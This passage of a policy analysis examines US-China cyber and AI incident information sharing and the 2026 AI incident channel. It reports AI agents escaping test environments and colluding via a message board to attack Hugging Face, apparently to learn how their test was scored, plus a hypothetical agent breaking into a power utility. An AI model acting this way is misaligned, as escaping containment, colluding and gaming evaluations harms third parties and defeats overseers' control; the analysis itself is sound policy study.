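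It is not clear how much of this involves the United States. The list of CNCERT's partners is not public, and Cary and Del Rosso could not obtain it. CNCERT would have had many cases to raise with its American counterpart. It counted 7,731 malicious programs or servers originating in the United States that controlled 3.23 million computers in mainland China in 2017, China Daily reported. But there are no public figures on how many requests CNCERT sent to its counterpart or how many were answered.

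Chinese technical teams share platforms with political rivals. Zhao (2018) describes a data exchange among Asia-Pacific CERTs with 28 registered teams, including those of China, Japan and Taiwan. Between November 2012 and September 2016, members shared more than 22,000 items, such as malicious web addresses and vulnerabilities, and the monthly average rose from 228 to 721. The figures don't show whether the Chinese and Taiwanese teams sent each other anything. No American team is listed, though the group is regional.

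American and Chinese teams can also meet through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a worldwide association founded in 1990. It had 492 member teams in 92 countries in September 2019. That month it suspended Huawei, which the US government had put on the Entity List in May. Huawei lost access to private threat discussions and to an automated system for sharing malware information, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*.

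FIRST said it regretted the decision. The problem was that nobody was sure whether the information members shared counted as a restricted export (Council on Foreign Relations, 2019). The U.S. Department of Commerce later allowed American companies to share some technology with Huawei for work on technical standards, but FIRST does not seem to have readmitted Huawei soon afterwards. TF-CSIRT, a European association of response teams, still listed Huawei as a non-member in a record last updated in November 2025.

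FIRST suspended Huawei because of American export law, as the political view would predict. Fear of Chinese spies does not explain the suspension very well. Members who worried mainly about helping Chinese intelligence would have had more reason to exclude CNCERT, which is part of the Chinese state and passes flaw information to a Ministry of State Security office. Yet Ransomware.live's *22 CSIRTs / CERTs in China*, a list from July 2026, still includes CNCERT as a FIRST team. Spying matters indirectly, since Washington says that Huawei's equipment gives the Chinese government secret access to networks, which Huawei denies. FIRST also suspended a team from the Russian security company Kaspersky in March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

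### Police cases and newer restrictions

Joint criminal cases follow relations between the two governments most closely. The two sides took down some botnets together after the 2015 agreement, China suspended legal assistance in 2022, and by July 2026 their police were again working together on drugs and online fraud. Fraud investigators often need to know who rented a server or registered a web address, so the two police forces may be exchanging some technical information that an intrusion case would also require. However, none of the cases China has publicised this year involves an intrusion.

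Newer Chinese rules could further reduce private exchange. According to Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement*, changes to the law in late 2025 tightened testing and certification of security products. If these checks keep foreign products out of Chinese networks, foreign security companies will see fewer of the attacks there, and their Chinese customers will lose warnings based on attacks elsewhere. The existing routes have stayed open in 2026. CNCERT still appeared as a FIRST team in July, and anyone in China could read the advisory on Chinese hackers that the NSA and the FBI published in October.

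### The cases against the three views

The three views are about governments, but the table also applies them to companies and individual engineers, who were most of the senders here. The middle columns show whether the information would be likely to cross under each view.

| Information | Sender and receiver | Relations | Spying | Attribution | Politics | Did it cross? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
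| Unfixed Log4j flaw, 2021 | Alibaba engineer to Apache | Poor | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Date of Alibaba's report, July 2022 | Chinese ministry to US review board | Poor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Early flaw details, until July 2025 | Microsoft to Chinese firms | Varied | No | Yes | At times | Yes |
| Early flaw details, since July 2025 | Microsoft to Chinese firms | Strained | No | Yes | No | No |
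| Private malware data, from September 2019 | FIRST members to Huawei | Poor | No | Yes | No | No |
| Published advisories | Either side to everyone | Any | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leads on crimes, late 2022 | Police to police | Poor | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Leads on crimes, 2026 | Police to police | Better | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for drugs and fraud |

Each view fits five of the eight rows, so the count does not favour any of them. The police cases and Huawei's suspension favour the political view. Microsoft's restrictions favour the spying view, though its long tolerance of earlier leaks does not. The Log4j report fits the attribution view best because it contained no accusation, but it may show only that engineers behave differently from governments. The ministry's answer to the American board counts slightly against the political view because it came less than a month before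 Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, though it contained little more than a date and some praise. Published advisories fit all three views, so they do not help distinguish between them.

The spying and attribution views differ most on whether one government would send the other fresh indicators from an intrusion that either might have carried out, and no public case tests this. The CERTs' private requests might include examples, but neither side has published them.

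## The AI incident channel agreed in 2026

The AI incident channel will depend on officials in both countries, unlike the exchanges between researchers and companies. The two governments announced it on 26 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, and each described it in a single sentence.

### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials had held formal talks on AI before. In November 2023 the two governments recognised the need for such talks, and in May 2024 they met in Geneva. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published by Sandia National Laboratories, calls the results modest.

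Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the Geneva talks for the United States. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended after the American presidency changed hands two months later. Asia Society attributes its end mainly to how Washington had staffed it.

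Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Washington and Beijing wanted different things from the Geneva talks. Washington treated them as a specialised way to manage AI risks. Beijing seemed to regard them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had regarded earlier climate talks. Beijing suspended climate cooperation in 2022, so it could suspend AI talks too.

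### From Beijing in May to New York in September

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Public accounts of the preparations conflicted. Two people briefed on the plans told Reuters that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead AI talks in mid-September, while a White House official said there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting" at that time. GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks* carried both statements.

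The talks took place on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Bessent proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent described this as a line of communication, not a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips, although Beijing has pressed for years to reopen that issue.

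The two sides described the meeting very differently. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an emergency line for AI safety incidents. He gave runaway agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) and non-state actors as examples of the risks, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on the subject, which said that the teams had talked about AI. It did not mention the American proposal.

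On 24 September, the day the presidents were due to meet, a New York Times reporter asked Guo whether China had agreed to the emergency line. Guo replied that Beijing had already published information about the trade talks and referred specific questions to "the competent department", according to *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线* (2026) by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. He did not deny an agreement, and Beijing confirmed one two days later. He was probably waiting for the presidents to finish, as the political explanation would predict. His answer also suggests that the foreign ministry, which had led the Geneva talks, now considered the line another department's responsibility.

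### The two texts of 26 September

The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on Friday night. The Chinese list of results, the state broadcaster CCTV's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), followed on Saturday. AI is the seventh of its eight points, between drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo.

The two governments agreed on a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and on a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to the English wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither quoted passage includes "hotline" or "emergency", though Bessent had spoken of an emergency line and some commentators had compared the idea to the Cold War "red telephone".

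The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, while Beijing wrote that they had agreed to establish it. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, and Beijing promised it "in" November. These differences mattered little once November arrived. Both governments called the promised exchange the "next" one, so they were evidently counting the New York talks as the first, as China's state radio (2026) did.

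The third difference is the name of the technology. The White House text covers "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text covers "AI incidents". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) both report that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the new term. But Beijing kept the ordinary Chinese word for AI in its own list and "AI" in the English translation.

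Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An American official who wanted to avoid sending a notice could therefore argue that an accident with an ordinary model was not an SI incident. This is unlikely to cause trouble while the White House uses "SI" and "AI" interchangeably, but a later administration may not. Neither text contains a definition that would settle the question.

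The two governments also set limits on the dialogue within days of announcing it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

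When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be enough as a framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He described the AI talks with Washington as integral to a constructive bilateral relationship, which fits Geopolitechs' reading of what Beijing wanted in 2024. Washington and Beijing disagree about global rules for AI, but they can report incidents to each other without settling that disagreement.

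### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit organisation in New York, that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said the purpose was partly to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems.

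The channel was still unfinished at that point. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) described creating it as one of the tasks of the Shenzhen dialogue. The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported Bessent as saying that the two governments were setting it up. *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV (凤凰卫视), described it only as something the American side hoped to build with China.

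Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a news aggregator's summary. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but not exactly what it means. China's Xinhua, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that they agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship, and that Xi saw the key as concrete action to carry out what the presidents had already agreed. The incident channel is one of those earlier agreements, so the plan would be a natural place to work out its details.

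The clearest result on AI concerned weapons. The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He then gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both. Even the narrower version goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the agreement is about how armies use AI and does not cover when to report an accident.

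It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November or whether the channel is operating in early December. The presidents discussed AI, and their officials may have held a separate session alongside the summit, but Bessent mentioned neither such a session nor a working channel in the remarks to CNBC that AsiaOne reported.

A delay would not be surprising. The 2015 hotline started more than 14 months after Obama and Xi agreed to it, and at that pace the AI channel would open in late 2027. By the tenth week after the 2015 agreement, when the first cybercrime dialogue approved guidelines for requests, officials had published an outline of their next steps. Ten weeks after the September announcement, nothing comparable seems to be public for AI incidents.

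### What the texts leave open

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent that looks for weaknesses in software. The agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into the network of Lakeshore Power. The Chinese company notices after two hours and shuts the agent down, and no customers lose power.

Beijing would first have to decide whether a break-in at a power company counted as an incident. Bessent's September proposal covered national security events, and in November he spoke of "serious" incidents, which could be a lower standard. The break-in might meet either standard, or neither if near misses don't count. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which kinds of incidents would justify using the channel, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) made the same point seven weeks later.

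Incidents that stay inside one country are harder to classify. In his CNBC interview, Bessent discussed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and blamed the company's managers, not the agents. The attack looks like the kind of runaway behaviour he wanted to discuss with China. But the September texts don't specify whether American officials should tell Beijing about a similar attack if it caused no harm in China.

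The texts also leave open who makes that decision. Presumably each government would judge its own incidents, since only the sender knows there is something to report. But Lakeshore's engineers might find traces of the agent before any notice arrived. If Washington then considered the break-in serious and Beijing did not, the two governments would have no agreed way to resolve the disagreement except to raise it at the next dialogue.

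Someone in Beijing would then have to know whom to contact. The Treasury led the American side of the talks and a vice-premier responsible for trade led the Chinese side, but neither team handles network break-ins day to day. EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel. Candidates on the Chinese side include the foreign ministry, which led in 2024, and the agencies that supported it then, including the internet regulator and the industry ministry. Each would pass a warning to different people.

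No public text sets a deadline. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants either side to be able to send "prompt" warnings. The defence line allows 48 hours or more before senior officials talk. If the AI channel worked at the same speed, the warning about the agent could reach Washington two days after the company had shut it down.

The notice could contain very little or a great deal. Beijing might say only that a Chinese company had lost control of an agent for two hours. American utilities would then know to check their systems, but not what to look for. Beijing could add the server addresses the agent had used, which Lakeshore could search for in its logs. It could also explain how the agent had escaped. That would help American laboratories test their own models for the same weakness, but it would also reveal a good deal about the Chinese model.

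Much of this information would start with the company, but the September texts contain no role for companies. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported before the New York talks that Washington meant to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. If that idea has been dropped, each government will have to find out about incidents through its domestic rules before it can warn the other.

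Finally, the texts do not commit the receiver to anything, so Washington would not have to acknowledge the notice, answer questions or keep it confidential. Beijing would not have to send the agent's records or later report what had gone wrong.

### Beside the 2015 agreement

| | 2015 agreement | 2026 channel |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A request for information or help about malicious cyber activity | An AI incident, with no definition |
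| Duty to respond | A "timely" response, within each side's own laws | None |
| Agencies in charge | US Justice and Homeland Security departments; Chinese police ministry | None specified |
| Review meetings | Twice a year, partly to check how each side had answered requests | A dialogue in November 2026, with no schedule after that and no stated task of reviewing notices |

The 2026 text is less detailed than the 2015 promises on every line of the table. The 2015 promises were loose, but an official whose request went unanswered could at least point to a sentence the other side had agreed to. An official who learns of an AI incident from the newspapers will find it hard to show that anyone broke the September 2026 agreement.

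In other ways the new channel is better suited to warnings. The 2015 assistance clause applied only to requests, whereas Bessent has described the AI channel as a way to send unprompted alerts about incidents involving the sender's own models. That would help in the case of the runaway agent at Lakeshore, because the Chinese company knows about the break-in before the Americans know what to ask. The older clause might not cover that case, because it concerned "malicious" activity and nobody at the company meant any harm. However, this advantage depends on Bessent's description, which Beijing has not publicly endorsed. The agreed sentence refers only to communication about incidents.

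The channel also has unusually senior sponsors in Trump and Xi, who met three times between May and November 2026 and expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an effort to make the better relations last, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

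The AI talks grew out of trade negotiations, and the same negotiators now handle AI, tariffs and rare earths. A dispute over tariffs or rare earths could therefore delay progress on AI. The 2017 cyber dialogue had the same weakness. Greer kept chip controls out of the September talks, but the US Commerce Department tightened them again three days before the Shenzhen summit, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in overseas data centres. The tariff truce expires in January 2027, and its future may depend on the meeting in Miami.

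## Whether AI incidents would meet the same obstacles

A government that uses the AI incident channel will often be reporting a mistake by its own side. If a Chinese company's runaway agent broke into Lakeshore Power, Beijing would have to tell Washington that the company had lost control of it. In the earlier Lakeshore case, Washington would have been asking for help against an unknown attacker. Some of the reasons governments stay silent about cyberattacks don't apply to accidents, but embarrassment and commercial rivalry give them new reasons not to report.

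### When there is no culprit to warn

According to the spying explanation, governments stay silent because a warning may reach the intruder. An accident has no intruder, so Beijing would lose little by telling Washington which servers the runaway agent had used. The company has shut the agent down, and nobody plans to use those servers again.

The threshold model can show how much difference this makes. Sharing is worthwhile when *p*, the chance that the receiver caused the incident, is below *b* / (*b* + *c*), where *b* is the benefit of sharing and *c* is the harm. For indicators from an ordinary intrusion, *b* was 1 and *c* was 4, so the threshold was 20%.

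Now suppose that an American company loses control of an agent, and officials see a 2% chance that China caused this by tampering with the model. If China did, a report would help it tamper again with an advanced American system, so *c* rises to 20. The threshold falls to 1/21 (just under 5%), but 2% is still below it. The officials expect to gain 0.98 and lose 0.4 from sharing, so they should share. They should stay silent only if *c* is above 49.

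But *c* covers only the harm from a guilty receiver. A report about an AI model can also hurt the sender when the receiver is innocent, because Chinese laboratories compete with American ones and could learn from the report. The model's *d* covers this harm and lowers the threshold to (*b* − *d*) / (*b* + *c*). If *p* is almost zero, the decision depends on whether the benefit is larger than *d*. The table again uses invented values.

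| What the sender shares about its own agent | *b* | *c* | *d* | Share if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare notice | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Server addresses the agent used | 1 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| How the agent escaped, before a fix | 2 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.016 |
| How the agent escaped, after a fix | 2 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.047 |
| The agent's full records | 2.5 | 40 | 5 | Never |

If *p* were 2%, the officials would send the notice and the addresses at once, explain the escape after fixing the weakness, and withhold the full records. Their main worry would be that a competitor could learn from what they shared, rather than that it might warn a culprit.

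American officials have had recent reasons to set *d* high. On 8 September 2026, 12 days before Bessent proposed the channel, the NSA and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July.

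A runaway agent's records are also outputs of a strong model, the kind of material the agencies accused Chinese companies of taking. Sending the records to Beijing would probably provide too few outputs to matter, because distillation usually needs a very large number. The records could do more damage by showing how a laboratory monitors its models and which safeguards failed.

Beijing has similar worries. A report on a Chinese agent could reveal which chips it ran on, and Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. It could also contain signs that the company trained the agent on an American model's outputs. American officials could then use the safety report as evidence for sanctions. However, several Chinese companies have less to hide about their models, because they publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and American researchers can already study those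 models directly.

Some AI incidents are deliberate attacks. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. If Washington had privately told Beijing about the campaign first, it would have told the suspected culprit what Anthropic had noticed. Here *p* was close to 1, and the spying explanation applies as fully as it does to any other intrusion. By publishing its report, Anthropic also informed Beijing, but it warned other companies and possible victims at the same time.

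Officials may not know at first which kind of incident they face. When an agent starts attacking a power company, its makers may need hours to find out whether it has malfunctioned or someone has hijacked it. *P* might start at 30% and not fall to 2% until the next day. With the values in the table, officials could send a bare notice immediately but should withhold the server addresses until they have largely ruled out Chinese involvement.

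### What rivals can share at low risk

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four risks of joint safety work. The work could make AI more dangerous everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

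They judged two areas less risky than the others. These were research on verification, meaning ways to check claims about AI systems, and shared protocols, which mostly set out what both sides already know. They saw more difficulty in shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters, and in joint methods for testing models. Testing how well a model can hack may require sensitive knowledge, and the techniques that bring out a model's full abilities can also help a rival improve its own models.

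The protocols include incident standards. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how large one must be before anyone has to report it, and who should receive which information. The September 2026 texts settled none of these questions. American and Chinese officials could therefore fill the largest gaps in their agreement without revealing anything about a particular model. However, the low rating applies to writing the standards, not to sending reports under them. The paper also warns that states use standard-setting to promote their own interests.

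Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, ranks types of information by how much trust is needed to share them. The paper covers what the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, should share with an international network of such institutes, which did not include China. Definitions of an AI incident are in the safest group, the "No Brainers". Detailed reports on cyber incidents at leading AI companies could show thieves where the companies are vulnerable if they leaked, so they are in the "High Trust" group with secret model weights. Thurnherr thinks the institutes could perhaps share less detailed versions of the reports.

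If detailed reports are too sensitive to share within a network of mostly friendly governments, they are even less suitable to share with Beijing. But Thurnherr was writing about break-ins at AI companies, not accidents caused by their models. Sharing a report on a runaway agent might require less trust if the report left out the company's defences. The two papers are not independent evidence, since Thurnherr co-wrote the other one. Both also rely on judgement rather than a record of how sharing reports between rivals has turned out.

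The United States has shared more than definitions with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries gained from preventing an accident that could have led to war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. A method of keeping AI agents inside a test environment might meet the same conditions, as long as the explanation did not reveal how to get them out.

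### Telling an accident from an attack

In September 2026, the American security expert Melanie Sisson, of the Brookings Institution, and the Chinese security expert Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University, proposed safeguards for AI incidents. Both took part in a dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their central fear, that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave the other government only minutes to decide whether it was under attack.

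Sisson points out that an autonomous system could malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The affected country might struggle to tell any of these from an attack its rival had ordered. She argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure.

Jiang worries that an AI system guarding an American network could detect suspicious activity from China and automatically block or disable the computers behind it. Chinese systems could classify this as an attack and strike back, perhaps before anyone in either government knew that the exchange had begun. Jiang proposes a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

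Such a notice avoids much of the trouble over attribution. When Beijing reports its own company's accident, it accuses nobody, and it identifies the machine and its owner on the first day, which might otherwise take investigators weeks. American officials would still have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the break-in, since the logs at Lakeshore could look the same whether or not someone had.

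A government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. How much a notice is worth therefore depends on how often an attacker would send a false one. Suppose that Washington finds the Chinese agent in Lakeshore's network and thinks accident and attack equally likely. Suppose also that Beijing would report 80% of real accidents within an hour, but would send a false notice in only 20% of attacks. After a notice, the chance that it was an accident is

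(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If Beijing would send notices equally often in both cases, Washington would learn nothing and should stay at 50%.

A channel also creates a risk that silence will be misread. By the same numbers, if an hour passes without a notice, the chance that the incident was an accident falls to 20%. But Beijing may be silent only because officials are still waiting for permission to call. If Washington expects prompt notices and the Chinese system can't send them, an accident will look more like an attack than it would have with no channel. Both sides therefore need a realistic idea of how fast the other can send a notice.

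Timing also affects how believable a notice is. An attacker who warns Lakeshore's engineers before the breakers open risks the attack, because the engineers could lock the agent out. After the power has failed, the attacker risks almost nothing by sending a false notice. An early notice is also more convincing if it contains something the engineers can check, such as the agent's server addresses. Timing is less useful for judging notices from spies, who may already have copied what they wanted and can call the intrusion an accident without giving anything up.

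Outside inspection would help only with some claims. In *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) observes that inspectors and satellites can count nuclear warheads, whereas outsiders can't see inside a private AI model and must rely on the party involved to say how serious an accident was. Bucknall and colleagues describe methods that could eventually let outsiders confirm which data or how much computing power a company had used to train a model, but these methods would not show whether an official had ordered an AI agent to break into a power company's systems.

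Sisson's rule would not settle that question either, but if both governments had promised that only humans could start such attacks, neither could defend one by saying that the machine had decided. Jiang adds that the two governments need a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because without one they could use the term for very different degrees of autonomy. When AsiaOne reported the proposals in mid-September, neither government had publicly endorsed them.

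### Trust, permission and the missing companies

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues that the two governments can use the channel without first trusting each other. He told Lim and Kok that the governments only have to accept that both are vulnerable. Named contacts, an agreed way to classify incidents and emergency procedures would then help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

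The two governments appear to worry about similar things. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents. It found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk, including concern about unreliable systems, with the exception of privacy. But the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, which was one of their main American sources. Even if both governments fear the same accident, they may not be willing to tell each other about it.

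The history of cyber cooperation gives Sun's argument mixed support. In 2020 the Chinese military took General Milley's call when relations were terrible, because it feared an American attack. Criminals threatened both countries in 2015, but the dialogue set up to deal with them still lapsed. A shared danger probably makes up for a lack of trust only if both leaderships see it as urgent.

Manoj Harjani, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agrees that the notification system would be easy to set up but questions whether the two governments would use it effectively. China did not answer several American calls in earlier crises, and an AI accident may allow much less time to respond than a collision at sea. Jiang's message that an event is "still under investigation" would be the easiest one for leaders to authorise in advance, because the sender would not have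 to admit anything or commit to an explanation.

Officials would also have to decide who answers. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese foreign ministry has assigned AI to its arms control department, which already handles nuclear weapons and missiles. The US government divides the subject among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and others. Trade negotiators agreed on the new channel, so neither side's arms control specialists are clearly responsible for it.

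Beijing has a reasonable objection to letting Washington define a reportable incident. Wang writes that if one side sets the definition, it can use the communication line to pressure the other whenever it likes. Washington could demand explanations from Chinese laboratories while treating its own military's AI errors as secret. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees an American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem in the competition over AI. He still expects the two countries to cooperate where their interests coincide.

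American officials, by contrast, fear that Beijing would treat safety notices as another favour it could withdraw. In 2022 China suspended police cooperation over an unrelated visit to Taiwan. It could likewise stop sending notices after a quarrel over chips or tariffs, when each side would be most likely to suspect the other of an attack. By then, Washington would have disclosed its own failures to a rival. Both governments could lower this risk by agreeing in writing to continue the notices during disputes, though the 2015 promises show that such an agreement would guarantee little.

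Private companies will usually know about an accident first, but they have no role in the channel. Harjani expects companies in both countries to keep pressing for an advantage. They also have legal reasons to keep quiet. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that poor safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. A company that expects a lawsuit may consult lawyers before it tells the government. Chinese companies must report serious incidents, but the 2025 rules mainly concern a company's own networks and may not cover damage its agent does to someone else's.

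### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, about 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart communicated through a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and their main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published these findings in August. Wang dates the events to 8–13 July and says that the agents obtained private data.

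The AI incident channel did not exist yet, but Washington could have contacted Beijing in other ways if OpenAI had told it in time. A bare notice on the first day might have said that an American company's agents had left their test and were attacking outside computers. China would have gained the most from this because Chinese companies publish models on Hugging Face and could have checked whether anyone had altered them.

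Washington would have gained some protection against a misunderstanding. If the agents had moved to a Chinese network, investigators there would have seen a skilled intrusion coming from American computers and might well have suspected the NSA. In return, Washington would have had to tell a competitor about an embarrassing failure before OpenAI had explained it to the public.

The agents' server addresses would have been almost as safe to share, because OpenAI could stop its own agents and no foreign government was directing them. Chinese defenders could have searched their logs for the addresses and either found a related break-in or ruled one out.

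Details of the weaknesses had to be handled more carefully. Hugging Face had to know at once how the agents had got in, and OpenAI had to repair its test environment. If Washington had sent the details to Beijing before the repairs, Chinese intelligence could have used them against either company. After the repairs, Chinese laboratories could have used a general description of the weaknesses to check their own test environments. Americans would also have benefited if this prevented a similar escape in China.

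Other laboratories would probably learn most from the forensic findings, because their agents may also start working together when their makers expect them to work alone. The complete messages would have revealed much about how well OpenAI's models can hack. OpenAI and METR later published accounts of the attack, so Beijing could read the main findings without Washington's help. A private report would have added mainly the details OpenAI had withheld, which Washington had the most reason to protect.

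Once OpenAI had identified the agents as its own, nobody had to work out whose they were. But if they had damaged a Chinese company, Beijing could still have asked whether an American agency had encouraged or at least tolerated the attack. An explanation would have been more convincing in July than in August, after the Chinese had found the damage themselves.

If a Chinese company's agents had attacked Hugging Face instead, Beijing would have had much more to gain from notifying Washington early. American investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders from China, and Volt Typhoon had given them good reason to suspect the state. Beijing would also have had more to lose, because Washington might have responded by sanctioning the company. A promise not to punish companies for accidents they report promptly could reduce that risk, but neither government appears to have made one.

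### The Chinese cargo ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN revealed that the US military had nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report made using AI (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The report, which circulated that spring during the war with Iran, claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

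*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look reliable. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and stopped the operation.

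The account comes from four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". That may be too strong, since China might have responded to a boarding with protests rather than force. But armed Americans on a Chinese ship in a war zone could still have caused a serious crisis.

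Wang suggests that the near miss led to the AI incident channel, because CNN published its story two days before Bessent proposed the channel. The dates are weak evidence, since the presidents had discussed an AI dialogue in May and officials were already planning the September meeting when the story appeared. American negotiators may have known about the ship since the spring, but neither government has publicly linked it to the channel.

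After stopping the operation, Washington could have sent Beijing a bare notice that American forces had approached a Chinese ship by mistake. The notice might have calmed Chinese commanders if the crew had already reported the aircraft. But if nobody in China had noticed anything, it would have given Beijing a grievance with little immediate benefit to Washington. When a reporter asked in September, the Chinese foreign ministry said it did not know about the case, according to Wang. The reply could mean that Washington had never told Beijing, or that Beijing did not want a quarrel just before Xi's visit.

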